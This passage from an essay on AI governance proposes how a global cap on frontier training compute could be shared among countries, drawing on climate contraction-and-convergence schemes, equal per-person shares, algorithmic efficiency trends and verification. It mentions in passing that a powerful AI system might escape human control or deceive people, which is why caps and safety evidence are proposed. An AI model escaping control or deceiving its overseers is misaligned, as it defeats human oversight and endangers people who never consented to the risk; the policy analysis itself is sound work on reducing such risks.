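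Wittmann also proves that the cumulative population weight is the same for every country, as long as population shares are frozen. All countries use the same population weight in each year, so each country's total over the years combines its base-year share and its population share in the same proportions as every other country's. No country can therefore have secured a slower transition than another.

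The theorem is useful because it lets governments compare complicated schedules with a single number.

| Schedule over ten years, level cap | Cumulative population weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-year form, linear | 0.55 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| GCI's form, linear | 0.73 | 23% | 16% | 61% |
| GCI's form, exponential, a = 4 | 0.45 | 43% | 16% | 41% |

A's total varies by 20 percentage points, or 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which equals two years of the world's cap. A treaty that specified only a base year and a convergence year would leave that difference undecided.

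Governments could also choose the cumulative weight first and then look for a schedule that produces it. For A to receive 30% of the ten-year total, the weight would have to be about 0.63. Wittmann allows any schedule in which the weight never falls and reaches 1 in the convergence year. With a level cap and the same convergence year, A's ten-year total could therefore range from 4%, if the weight jumps almost to 1 in the first year and gives equal shares at once, to about 68%, if it stays near zero until the last year.

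One schedule on Wittmann's list could make a compromise easier. Its population weight follows an S-shaped curve, 3x² − 2x³, where x is the fraction of the period that has passed, so the weight rises slowly at the start and end. Over ten years with a level cap, its cumulative weight is 0.55, the same as for the straight line, so every bloc receives the same total. But A's share falls by only 2 points in the first year, instead of 7.1. By the end of year five, C would have received about 2 × 10^27 FLOP less than on the straight line, and it would make up the difference by year ten. Whether C should accept depends on how much it could do with compute in the early years. If it still had few data centres, it might lose very little.

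The cumulative weight can't replace the yearly entitlements. In a 2014 climate proposal that Wittmann describes, Raupach and colleagues apply a single weight to the whole remaining carbon budget, then work out a path for each country. If a compute treaty gave A its 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP as a single total to use at any time, A could use more than three and a half years' worth of the world's cap in the first year. Timing matters less for carbon dioxide because warming depends mostly on total emissions. Governments worried about a sudden jump in AI capabilities would want yearly limits as well.

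### The population base year

Wittmann's theorems hold each country's share of world population constant, but real population shares change. GCI's formula originally used current population figures every year, so each allocation depended only on numbers already available and nobody had to agree on forecasts. To meet the objection that this rewards population growth, GCI added the population base year, which it called the "population cutoff year". From that year on, the calculation keeps using the same population figures.

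Over ten years, compute shares would give governments very little incentive to raise birth rates. With a cap of 10^28 FLOP a year and a world population of about 8.3 billion, an equal share is around 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP a year. By Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of the compute used per chatbot query, each additional child would add enough to answer about 1,500 questions a year, or four a day.

*Convergence formula* explains that if population figures come from a fixed year, entitlements per person either don't become exactly equal in the convergence year or drift apart afterwards, because growing countries must spread a fixed share over more people. Suppose the treaty fixes the population shares at the outset, and B's real share then falls from 17% to 16% while C's rises from 79% to 80%. In year ten, B still gets 17% of the cap and C 79%, so B gets about 8% more per person than C. This gap is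 small compared with the differences between schedules, but it would widen if the population figures stayed fixed for several decades.

China's population is shrinking and much of Africa's is growing, so China would gain from an early population base year and most African countries from a late one. GCI's draft protocol would use the United Nations' median population estimates, let a majority of the parties ask for a review, and possibly freeze the figures from the convergence year. For a ten-year transition in compute, it would be simpler to fix the figures at the start. Governments could then print every country's percentage for every year in the treaty itself, so that no one could reinterpret the formula later. If the arrangement lasted beyond the convergence year, they could update the population figures every ten or twenty years, which would be the longest a growing country waited for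 its new inhabitants to count.

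## Whether shares of compute should end up equal per person

Contraction and convergence ends in equal shares per person because its supporters believe that everyone has the same claim to the atmosphere. The argument does not transfer directly to compute, since chips, unlike the atmosphere, are made by companies. It works better if governments treat a compute cap as a limit on danger and ask how much danger each party may create.

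### The case for equal shares of the atmosphere

In *Global warming in an unequal world*, Agarwal and Narain (1991) made an early case from India for equal shares per person. They described the claim that developing countries must share the blame for climate change as "environmental colonialism". They wanted countries to treat the natural systems that absorb carbon dioxide and methane as a global commons and share them through worldwide tradable permits.

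The philosopher Peter Singer (2002), in *One World*, a talk about his book of the same name, gave the reasoning for equal shares. With the role of states added, it has five steps:

1. The atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of greenhouse gas without serious harm.
2. Nobody made this capacity.
3. Nobody owned it in the past, so nobody has a prior claim to it.
4. Everyone therefore has an equal claim to use it.
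5. Each state holds the claims of its people.

Under the scheme in Project Syndicate's *A Fair Deal on Climate Change*, governments divide the world total by the world's population and give each country a quota equal to that per-person share times its own population. Countries that need more can buy it from countries that use less.

Singer started from roughly the total emissions that the Kyoto Protocol would have allowed if every country had joined. On that basis, the United States was using five times its equal share, China about 75% of its share and India about 35%. He concluded that no acceptable ethical principle would let the United States keep emitting so much while people elsewhere suffered the effects. But someone could agree and still want to divide the total according to need. Singer (2006), in *Ethics and Climate Change*, also makes only the safer claim that industrialised nations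 should do much more on any plausible principle.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from "nobody has a better claim" to "everyone should get the same amount". Environmental groups often justify it by saying that humanity owns the atmosphere in common, a view that had received little careful scrutiny when *Common atmospheric ownership and equal emissions entitlements* (Moellendorf 2011) examined it. Common ownership can also mean something other than equal division. *Immigration and Equal Ownership of the Earth* (Oberman 2017) distinguishes a model in which each person gets an equal share of the value of natural resources from one in which everyone may use them and nobody may exclude others. The second model cannot work under a cap, because whatever one country uses is unavailable to the rest, and the fastest country could use the whole year's total in January. The total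 therefore has to be divided, and equal shares are the obvious starting point when nobody can show a better claim.

### Owning chips and having permission to use them

Chips fail the first three steps. Factories can always make more of them, so any lasting scarcity would come from the treaty itself. Nvidia designs them, factories in Taiwan package them, and companies such as Microsoft pay for them, so a government could not validly claim an equal share of Microsoft's chips on the grounds that nobody made them.

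But people also design, build and pay for power stations, and Singer wanted to divide the atmosphere's capacity to absorb their emissions, not the power stations themselves. A compute treaty could likewise leave every chip with its owner and restrict only how the owner uses it.

On this view, the treaty grants permission to impose a risk. Governments would cap frontier compute because they feared that a powerful AI system might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Either could kill people in countries that have no data centres and never agreed to the risk. A company that buys a chip pays the manufacturer but doesn't compensate these people for the risk.

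The five steps then look more plausible. There may be a limit to how much frontier development the world can safely bear, though nobody has measured it. No company created that capacity or bought the right to use it up. Having trained large models in the past doesn't obviously give a company a right to keep endangering other people, though *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011) defends a claim of this kind for past emitters. If nobody has a better claim, equal claims are again the default.

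Armstrong (2014), in *Climate Justice and Territorial Rights*, points out that people create some of the earth's capacity to absorb carbon by planting trees. This is an exception to the idea that nobody made the capacity, and it could matter a good deal for AI. If someone extends a forest from five hectares to twenty, Armstrong thinks they have a strong claim to the benefits of the fifteen new hectares, at least before weighing other considerations.

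The equivalent for AI is safety research. Suppose one country's researchers find a reliable way to control advanced systems, and governments respond by raising the cap from 10^28 FLOP a year to 1.2 × 10^28. By Armstrong's reasoning, that country has some claim to the extra 2 × 10^27. A country that only builds more data centres has no such claim, because it hasn't increased the amount of compute the world can safely use. The United States could regain part of its advantage this way, since the leading laboratories are well placed to do the research, but it would have to earn that share by making AI safer.

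Governments might prefer to reward them with money. Armstrong rejects extra emission rights for countries that happen to have forests, but accepts that others may owe those countries a contribution to the cost of protecting the trees.

### Chips without an entitlement, and an entitlement without chips

One country could have large data centres but no entitlement, while another could have 1% of the world's people and an entitlement of 10^26 FLOP a year, but no chips.

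The first country's companies can still run existing models, forecast the weather, choose advertisements, or rent out their chips to someone with an entitlement, but they can't train frontier models of their own. Similarly, when a government limits the catch, a company that owns a fleet of trawlers still needs a quota to fish. The chips would probably lose some of their value, and owners who bought them before anyone proposed a cap could reasonably ask for compensation or time to adjust. Either remedy can deal with the sudden loss, so the loss does not justify a permanently larger share.

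The second country is allowed to train a model but has no chips to train it on. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, using the whole entitlement would take about 8,000 of them running all year. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost roughly $140 million. The country could pay this, build its own data centre, sell the entitlement if the treaty allowed it, or leave it unused.

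The price a country could get for its spare entitlements depends on the cap. Using up a world cap of 10^28 FLOP a year would take only about 800,000 of the 20 million H100s assumed earlier for the whole world. Entitlements would then be scarcer than chips, so countries with spare ones could ask a high price. Under a much looser cap, chips would run short first, and a spare entitlement would be worth very little.

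Governments that control chips could also stop the second country from renting them, much as American licensing rules already restrict Chinese companies. If the treaty also banned trading, the country's entitlement would be useful to it only for keeping the total down.

Owning compute is separate from having permission to use it, so dividing up the permission does not confiscate what anyone owns. But for the same reason, an equal entitlement falls far short of equal access to AI, and a poor country could receive its full share every year without ever training a model.

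### Equal compute, unequal risk

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever someone emits it, so a government that counts tonnes roughly measures harm. FLOP are a much poorer measure of it. Christoph's warning that "compute is not harm" is a serious problem for any argument that treats compute as a stand-in for risk.

Two countries could each use 10^26 FLOP, one to train a model that predicts the weather and the other to train one that breaks into computer networks. Both would use up the same entitlement, but only the second model would pose much threat to neighbouring countries. The same capability can also take very different amounts of compute. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) cites reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model for about $6 million that rivalled, on certain tasks, a Meta model costing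 about $80 million. If those reports are right, a skilled developer could use a fraction of the entitlement that a less skilled one needs and create as much risk.

Political philosophers have met this problem with natural resources. Brown (2016), in *Global equality of resources and the problem of valuation*, argues that applying a principle of equal shares requires a way to compare the value of different bundles of resources. *Natural Resources*, a paper on egalitarian claims, says that people who call for equal shares usually mean equal benefits, and asks whether anyone would seriously divide the world's resources by weight. Dividing AI risk by FLOP is a little like dividing resources by weight.

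The size of a single run matters too. An audience member objected to Singer that damage depends on total emissions, not emissions per person, so Vatican City might far exceed its share and do no harm, whereas India would do enormous damage by rising to its full share. An aggregate cap answers this objection for carbon, because the total stays the same however countries divide it. It works less well for AI if one enormous run is more dangerous than many small ones. Under a cap of 10^28 FLOP, a country with 17% of the world's people would get 1.7 × 10^27, enough for a run of the largest size Bornstein and Bedi describe. A country of one million people would get about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly a thousandth of such a run. Equal shares per person would therefore leave the power to build the most dangerous systems with a few populous countries, or with whoever bought enough entitlements. A ceiling on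 the size of each run would limit this.

Governments could also allocate equal shares in risk-weighted units, using multipliers like Christoph's. With his example multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5, a careful country could use nearly twice as much compute as a careless one with the same entitlement. This is the right result if the equal claim is to impose risk, but many latecomers would dislike it. They have fewer safety researchers, and they might suspect foreign evaluators of using the multiplier to reduce the share the treaty had given them. Latecomers would need a real say in choosing the evaluators.

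One can also ask whether anyone should be allowed to risk other people's lives at all. If the total amount of compute is reckless, dividing it equally would not make it less so. The argument for equal shares applies only once governments have settled on a total they are prepared to defend to the people who bear the risk, and it does not determine what that total should be.

### Need, capacity and governments that keep the money

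Some people would accept that everyone has a claim to the common total and still object to dividing it equally.

One reason against equal shares is need. Armstrong asks why egalitarians should insist on equal shares of one particular good when people's lives depend on many. Democracies insist on equal votes and don't give poor people extra votes to make up for their poverty, but he sees no comparable reason for equal emissions. A country that is poor in other ways might deserve a larger share. Greenhouse Development Rights, a rival climate plan described in the Global Commons Institute's briefing, follows this reasoning. It puts most of the cost on those who can pay without giving up necessities and who did most to cause the problem. It uses individuals' incomes, so a poor country's rich inhabitants count as rich.

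A defender of equal compute could answer that frontier training resembles voting more than emissions do, because whoever builds the most capable systems may gain power over everyone else. I don't think this answer succeeds.

A country with 1% of the entitlements has no say over how others use the remaining 99%. Votes on the size of the cap and on the safety rules would protect it more than its small share of the training.

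The better answer to the objection from need is that FLOP are a poor way to meet most needs. A clinic without a doctor might benefit from electricity, an internet connection and a model that speaks the local language, but it would not need a compute entitlement to run the model. Effoduh and colleagues argue that richer countries have a duty under human rights law to help close the gap in AI. They would judge progress by who receives the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards and whether poorer countries build their own abilities. A compute entitlement does little for most of these, so need is mainly a reason to give aid alongside equal shares. If rich countries agreed to equal shares and then refused the aid, the objection would regain much of its force. Even then, it would not justify today's distribution, because a division by need would usually give latecomers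 more than an equal share.

Another objection is that many countries couldn't use their share. Effoduh and colleagues report that about 600 million Africans, 43% of the continent's population, had no electricity in 2022. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, so giving African countries 18% of the cap could look like a waste.

Unused entitlements are less wasteful than they seem, because the cap is meant to limit risk and a model that is never trained poses none. Allocating the cap in proportion to existing capacity would also make the current gap between countries permanent, because investors have little reason to build a frontier data centre in a country that has no permission to run one.

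Another option is to let blocs trade their shares. Singer told his questioner that India and China could sell their spare emissions quotas, which would bring them money and a reason to keep their emissions low. The climate is affected equally whoever emits, but it matters a great deal who trains the most powerful AI models. Free trading could leave bloc A doing three-quarters of the frontier work after convergence, as it did before, and the other blocs would be no less dependent on A, although they would have been paid.

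The payments might also be small. To keep using 75% of a cap of 10^28 after its entitlement had fallen to 4%, A would have to buy 69 percentage points from C and 2 from B. If entitlements cost as much as renting the chips in the earlier example, C would receive a little under $10 billion a year, or about $1.50 per person. Scarcity could push the price far higher, but even at ten times that price C would receive only about $15 per person.

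That money would go to governments, which might keep it or spend it on surveillance. The argument about the atmosphere doesn't show that a state deserves its people's share. The state is a convenient holder of that share because it can inspect data centres and sign treaties. Armstrong similarly argues that some of the best defences of state control over natural resources justify it only as far as a state needs the resources to meet its citizens' basic rights.

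If a government keeps the proceeds from its people's share, they have a complaint against it, but other countries don't gain a right to that share. The treaty could require published accounts, or pay the money into a fund that the government doesn't control. Direct payments would be the purest solution, but at $1.50 a year, delivering them might use up most of the money. Rich countries have a similar problem, because an American entitlement would probably go to a handful of companies, and most Americans would see little of it.

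### The version that survives

The defensible argument for equal shares is narrower for compute than for the atmosphere. If governments cap frontier compute because it endangers everyone, each person has an equal initial claim to the value of the permits that governments issue. Anyone who wants a larger share has to give a reason, such as having made AI safer, and owning more chips is not enough. States hold these claims on behalf of their people, and the units in which permits are counted should reflect risk as far as evaluators can measure it.

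Whether shares of compute should end up equal per person depends on the reason for the cap. If governments limited compute only to save electricity, for example, they could not justify equal shares by pointing to the danger of AI.

The argument also leaves open what people should receive. Governments could auction every permission and divide the proceeds equally among the world's people. That would satisfy an equal claim to the permissions' value, even if American companies bought them all. A latecomer country that wants compute to train its own models has to argue further that depending on another country for such a powerful technology is dangerous. That argument supports a guaranteed minimum of usable compute, perhaps pooled among several small countries, more directly than exactly equal shares.

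## Whether the global cap should contract, stay level or grow

Governments can apply the sharing formula to a world total that falls, stays level or rises. In climate policy the total had to fall because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. Compute has no such physical effect, so governments would need another reason to shrink a compute cap. The best reason is that developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute, which makes a fixed cap looser every year. But nobody knows how fast this happens, and a shrinking cap would also give countries that are already ahead a larger share of the total.

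### What builds up

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mainly on total emissions since the industrial revolution and continues until emissions fall to about zero. Meyer's illustrative budget was 680 billion tonnes of carbon. Emitting about 10 billion tonnes a year, close to the present rate, would use this up in 68 years. Halving emissions and then holding them level would only extend that to 136 years, so the yearly total has to keep falling.

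The FLOP used in a training run do no further harm by themselves once the run ends, but the chips, the trained model and what the developers learned all remain. Any of these could be the AI equivalent of carbon in the atmosphere.

Chips are the weakest candidate because, although they accumulate, they wear out and governments can switch them off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that, as a last resort, states disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries check that they have done so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

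Trained models are harder to get rid of. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and governments may never be able to confirm that a developer has deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Barnett rates both the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model and algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. Algorithmic knowledge is probably the closest match to atmospheric carbon, because research adds to it every year and nobody can remove it.

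But governments cannot turn either models or knowledge into a budget to divide. Each tonne of carbon adds about the same amount of warming, whereas a thousand weather models might add no danger and a single model of another kind might add a great deal. If the danger comes from single models, it depends on whether anyone trains one above a certain level of capability, not on how much compute the world has used since the treaty began. If algorithms did not change, limits strict enough to prevent such a model this year would also prevent it next year, and governments would not need to tighten them.

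The build-up does make mistakes more serious. If governments set the cap too high and someone trains a dangerous model, lowering the cap afterwards won't undo the damage.

### Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

The main argument for contraction is that algorithms improve, so training a given model takes less compute over time. Suppose that a model able to help design a biological weapon takes 10^25 FLOP to train, and governments set a per-run ceiling just below that. If the compute needed falls to a third within a year, a developer can train the same model while staying well under the ceiling.

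*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) shows that if algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also do about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar as the year before, but this doesn't change how much computation a cap counted in FLOP allows.

To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the ceiling as fast as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If that compute falls by two-thirds every year, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^20 after ten years. A single H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could finish a run of that size in five days. Inspectors can find a data centre with thousands of chips, but they would struggle to find one chip. Barnett thinks governments would probably no longer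 be able to control AI through compute once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Contraction can therefore hold capability constant for a while, perhaps a decade, but not indefinitely.

The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3x, but from the falling price of running open models that reach a given benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Because this measures inference, it only indirectly supports an estimate about training.

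*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives another estimate, of about 6x, using a common capability scale built from many benchmarks. It checks its results by finding the first model to reach a given level on this scale, then looking for later models that matched it with less training compute.

The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line gives 16x a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60x. At those rates, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two to three months.

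The MIRI estimate measures catch-up, or how fast developers can match what someone has already achieved. Part of this comes from distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. Catch-up is the right thing to measure if a dangerous model already exists and governments want to stop others from copying it. If a cap has prevented anyone from training such a model, there is nothing to distil, and the compute needed would probably fall more slowly.

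At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay the same. The table applies each rate to the same ceiling.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What it measures | 10^25 FLOP ceiling after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (Gundlach) | Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed | 9 × 10^22 |
| 3x (Ho and colleagues) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
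| 6x (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | Training compute for a fixed score on a combined scale | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| 16x (MIRI, median) | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 9 × 10^12 |
| 60x (MIRI, weighted) | The same | 1.7 × 10^7 |

The last two rows cannot be literally true. An H100 would complete 1.7 × 10^7 operations in less than a millionth of a second, and no algorithm will train a frontier model in that time. Rates this high might hold for a year or two, but not for ten.

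The evidence is poor even for the lower rates. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and they can tune models to do well on benchmarks. Fitting trends to a handful of models sometimes gives absurd results, such as 30,000x a year. In Epoch AI's review of the literature, the error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x. The review, written by someone who worked on some of these estimates, gives a best guess of 10x a year and an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of 2–6x, taken from one 2024 study.

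To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap by about 38% a year if progress is 1.6x a year, 67% if it is 3x and 83% if it is 6x. A schedule written ten years in advance would therefore almost certainly be wrong. It would be better to have evaluators measure each year how much compute developers need to match a set of reference models, and to adjust the limits accordingly.

### Whether a cap would slow the algorithms as well

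Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress. If it did, governments wouldn't have to tighten the cap as quickly.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the experiments would have fit under various caps.

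About half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer. The original experiments on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of those briefly needed a lot of hardware.

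Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably won't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. An aggregate cap on frontier training would slow it even less than the caps in this study, because most of the study's experiments were far too small to count under a treaty on frontier runs.

The study may understate how much compute innovation takes. It leaves out failed experiments, much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up at scale, and everything that companies keep secret. But researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. Compute per innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow research noticeably, but they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what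 developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

Developers may need a lot of compute to benefit from an algorithm, even if inventing it took little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that save more compute in larger training runs: the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In one comparison, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. As developers trained larger models, the savings from these two changes grew, which looked like a steady stream of new discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller without growing compute.

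If this is right, progress would slow under a cap even if researchers kept inventing new methods. Shrinking the cap would also undo some earlier gains, because the best algorithms save less compute in smaller runs. The calculated reduction in the ceiling from 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP would then be too large.

It is too early to rely on this, though. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. It also gives little attention to better data. Epoch AI's review considers better data a major source of progress and notes that capabilities have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. AI systems may also take over more of the research, and they could do much of it by inference, which a cap on training does not limit.

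Governments could instead restrict research on algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving, a level cap would keep capability constant. Barnett believes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind, and suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. But such restrictions would be much harder to verify than a cap on data centres, since researchers can move abroad and states may hide their own programmes.

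### The case for a level cap

A level cap would slow AI progress without stopping it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. With training compute held level, it would grow only threefold. An advance that now takes a year would then take about two and a half years, or nearly six if algorithmic progress slowed to 1.6x a year.

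This might suit governments worried mainly about speed. They would have more time to test each generation of models before the next one arrived, and they wouldn't have to agree on a disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Companies would also know how much compute to plan for. Latecomers' entitlements would never fall merely because the world total was falling.

But the slower advance never ends. If algorithms improve 3x a year, then after ten years developers could do as much under the same cap as they could have done with about 59,000 times the compute at the start. A government that believes some systems are too dangerous to build at all can't accept this continued advance.

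Governments could deal with part of this by lowering the per-run ceiling and leaving the aggregate cap alone. Suppose the cap is 10^28 FLOP a year and the ceiling is 10^27, which allows ten runs at the ceiling. If the ceiling falls by two-thirds after a year of 3x progress, developers can carry out thirty runs at the new ceiling, each producing a model about as capable as before. Lowering the ceiling is enough if the main danger is one exceptionally powerful model. It works less well if the danger grows with the number of developers who have a powerful model, because each additional developer can misuse it or let someone steal it.

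### The case for a cap that grows

Governments might also let the cap rise as developers learn to make AI safe. Under Miotti's treaty, for example, an international agency could lift its ban if it saw compelling evidence of safety. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) adds that companies should have to show regulators that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low before training smaller but still risky systems.

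Miotti's examples of evidence include proof that a model can't deceive people on its own, or that getting around its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He compares this with nuclear power, where a company has to show that a reactor keeps the risk below a set level before operating it. An equivalent aggregate cap would stay level unless independent evaluators approved an increase, for example of 20% for the following year.

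The argument for growth is that AI can do a lot of good and that a permanent limit would be hard to defend once the danger had passed. A cap that rises with good evidence of safety would also reward companies for funding safety research, which they would have little reason to do under a fixed cap.

But Miotti admits that AI experts don't currently know how to show that a system is safe in this sense, so a cap that depended on such proof would not rise for now. Tests of this year's models also provide little evidence about next year's if those are much more capable. Evaluators would have to judge systems that nobody had yet built, while companies with billions of dollars at stake pressed them to approve.

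Setting the cap too high is also harder to correct than setting it too low. Governments can raise a low cap, but they can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. A low cap can still do permanent harm if it delays a medicine that would have saved lives. But a cap on frontier training doesn't restrict existing models or most medical research, so this harm is probably smaller than it first appears.

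The most defensible starting point is probably a level cap on total compute, with a per-run ceiling that falls as measured efficiency rises. Governments could lower the total if the number of powerful models became a problem in itself, and raise it only if evidence supported doing so. This would abandon the long-term contraction planned in Meyer's model, because nobody can say today what total would be safe in ten years.

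### How the path changes each bloc's total

The size of the cap affects how much of the ten-year total each bloc receives, but not its share in any single year. Under the linear schedule in the base-year form, a falling cap puts most of the world's compute in the early years, when A's share is largest, and a growing cap puts most of it in the later years, when C's share is largest.

In the table, the cap is 100 units in the base year, so A starts with 75 units, B with 15 and C with 10. The totals cover years one to ten, as does the cumulative population weight, which is the share of total compute allocated according to population.

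| | Falls 20% a year | Level | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in year ten | 10.7 | 100 | 102,400 |
| Cumulative population weight | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| A's share of the total | 48% | 36% | 11% |
| B's share of the total | 16% | 16% | 17% |
| C's share of the total | 36% | 48% | 72% |
| A's total in units | 172 | 360 | 22,600 |
| C's total in units | 129 | 480 | 147,700 |

Compared with a level cap, A loses about half its compute under the 20% fall, and C loses almost three-quarters. A's government might choose the falling cap if it cares most about staying ahead of its rivals, since A would receive more than C over the decade. If it wants as much compute as possible, it would choose growth, although A's share would be far smaller.

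Under the falling cap, C's share of the cap rises every year, from 10% to 79%, but its entitlement rises from 10 units to a peak of about 16 in year three and then falls to 8.5 in year ten. Any cap that falls by more than about 19% a year leaves C below its starting level by the convergence year, so poor countries that signed a treaty promising them equal shares would be allowed less frontier compute than before.

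A's entitlement falls much further, from 75 units to 0.4, but A has already trained its models and can go on using them.

Algorithmic progress softens this for C. If algorithms improve 3x a year, C's 8.5 units in year ten would achieve as much as about 500,000 units in the base year. Algorithmic progress at that rate would also far outpace a 20% annual contraction of the cap. After a decade the cap would be about a tenth of its original size, but what developers could do with it would have multiplied by 2.4 each year, or by more than 6,000 in total.

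At that rate of progress, holding capability constant would require cutting the cap by two-thirds each year. C's entitlement would fall immediately, from 10 units to 5.6 in year one. A would receive 64% of the ten-year total measured in FLOP, because almost all of that total would be allocated in the first few years. Measured by what the compute could achieve, A's share would be 36%, the same as under a level cap, so negotiators who quoted the 64% would be exaggerating A's advantage.

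That correction assumes that every country has equally good algorithms, but some developers are well ahead of others, and companies in A are unlikely to share their best methods. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and C's developers were two years behind, each of their FLOP would achieve only a ninth as much. A treaty that shrinks the cap because algorithms are improving should therefore give latecomers access to those improvements, at least where publishing them would not help others build dangerous systems.

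Under the doubling cap, A's entitlement rises from 75 units to almost 5,700 in year nine, then drops to about 4,100 in year ten. Doubling for ten years would raise a cap of 10^28 FLOP to about 10^31. Using all of that would take around 800 million H100-equivalents, about 40 times as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

### Convergence without giving up chips

If the world total grew fast enough, A could reach an equal share without losing any compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Suppose a treaty let the world total keep growing at that rate, A kept every chip it had, and every additional chip went to B or C.

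A would still hold 75 units, but its share would shrink as the total grew. When the total reached 1,875 units, A's share would be 4%, equal to its share of the world's population. This would take about two and a half years if the total grew 3.3x a year. It would take just over three years at 2.6x, a newer figure for growth over one year that Epoch AI published in November 2026.

For this to happen, B and C together would have to go from 25 units to 1,800, multiplying their compute by about 5.7 each year. Most new chips now go to the United States. If the starting total is the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, B and C would need to buy about 355 million more. Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, and Epoch AI puts its price at $37,000. Buying that much compute as B200s would cost more than $5 trillion, and the chips would draw about 170 gigawatts, not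 counting cooling. Future chips should be cheaper for the same work, but the bill would still be very large for countries that now buy few chips.

The factories' growth also depends on American customers. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, and warned that growth this fast might not last. If American companies stopped ordering additional chips, manufacturers would lose their largest buyers and might cancel new factories rather than sell to Africa or South Asia.

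A would also have to stay at exactly 75 units. The treaty would have to count computing power rather than the number of chips, because A's compute would keep rising if it could replace each worn-out chip with a faster one. The growth rate is also for all AI chips sold, not those running or used for frontier training. The example would apply to a treaty on frontier training only if the compute used for that training grew at the same pace.

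Most importantly, such a cap would hardly restrain AI development. The world's compute would grow almost 19-fold in two and a half years. With algorithms improving 3x a year, that would be equivalent to about 280 times as much compute.

A would also avoid an absolute loss under slower growth if it had longer to converge. Under the linear ten-year schedule, with a cap that grew by 34% a year, A's allocation would be nearly 200 units in year seven and return to its original 75 in year ten. By then the world total would have risen 19-fold. Governments will be tempted to grow the cap because nobody has to shut down a data centre and every bloc can claim to have gained. But if they adopted the cap because they feared what larger systems could do, growing it to settle the argument over shares would give up the protection it was meant to provide.

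## Choosing the convergence year

If governments don't raise the cap to settle the dispute over shares, the countries with the most compute have to give up part of their share, and the convergence year determines how quickly. Climate planners mostly chose dates around 2050. Compute needs a much earlier date, probably five or six years after the treaty starts, because chips wear out sooner than power stations and the most important years of AI development may come well before mid-century.

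### The dates that climate planners chose

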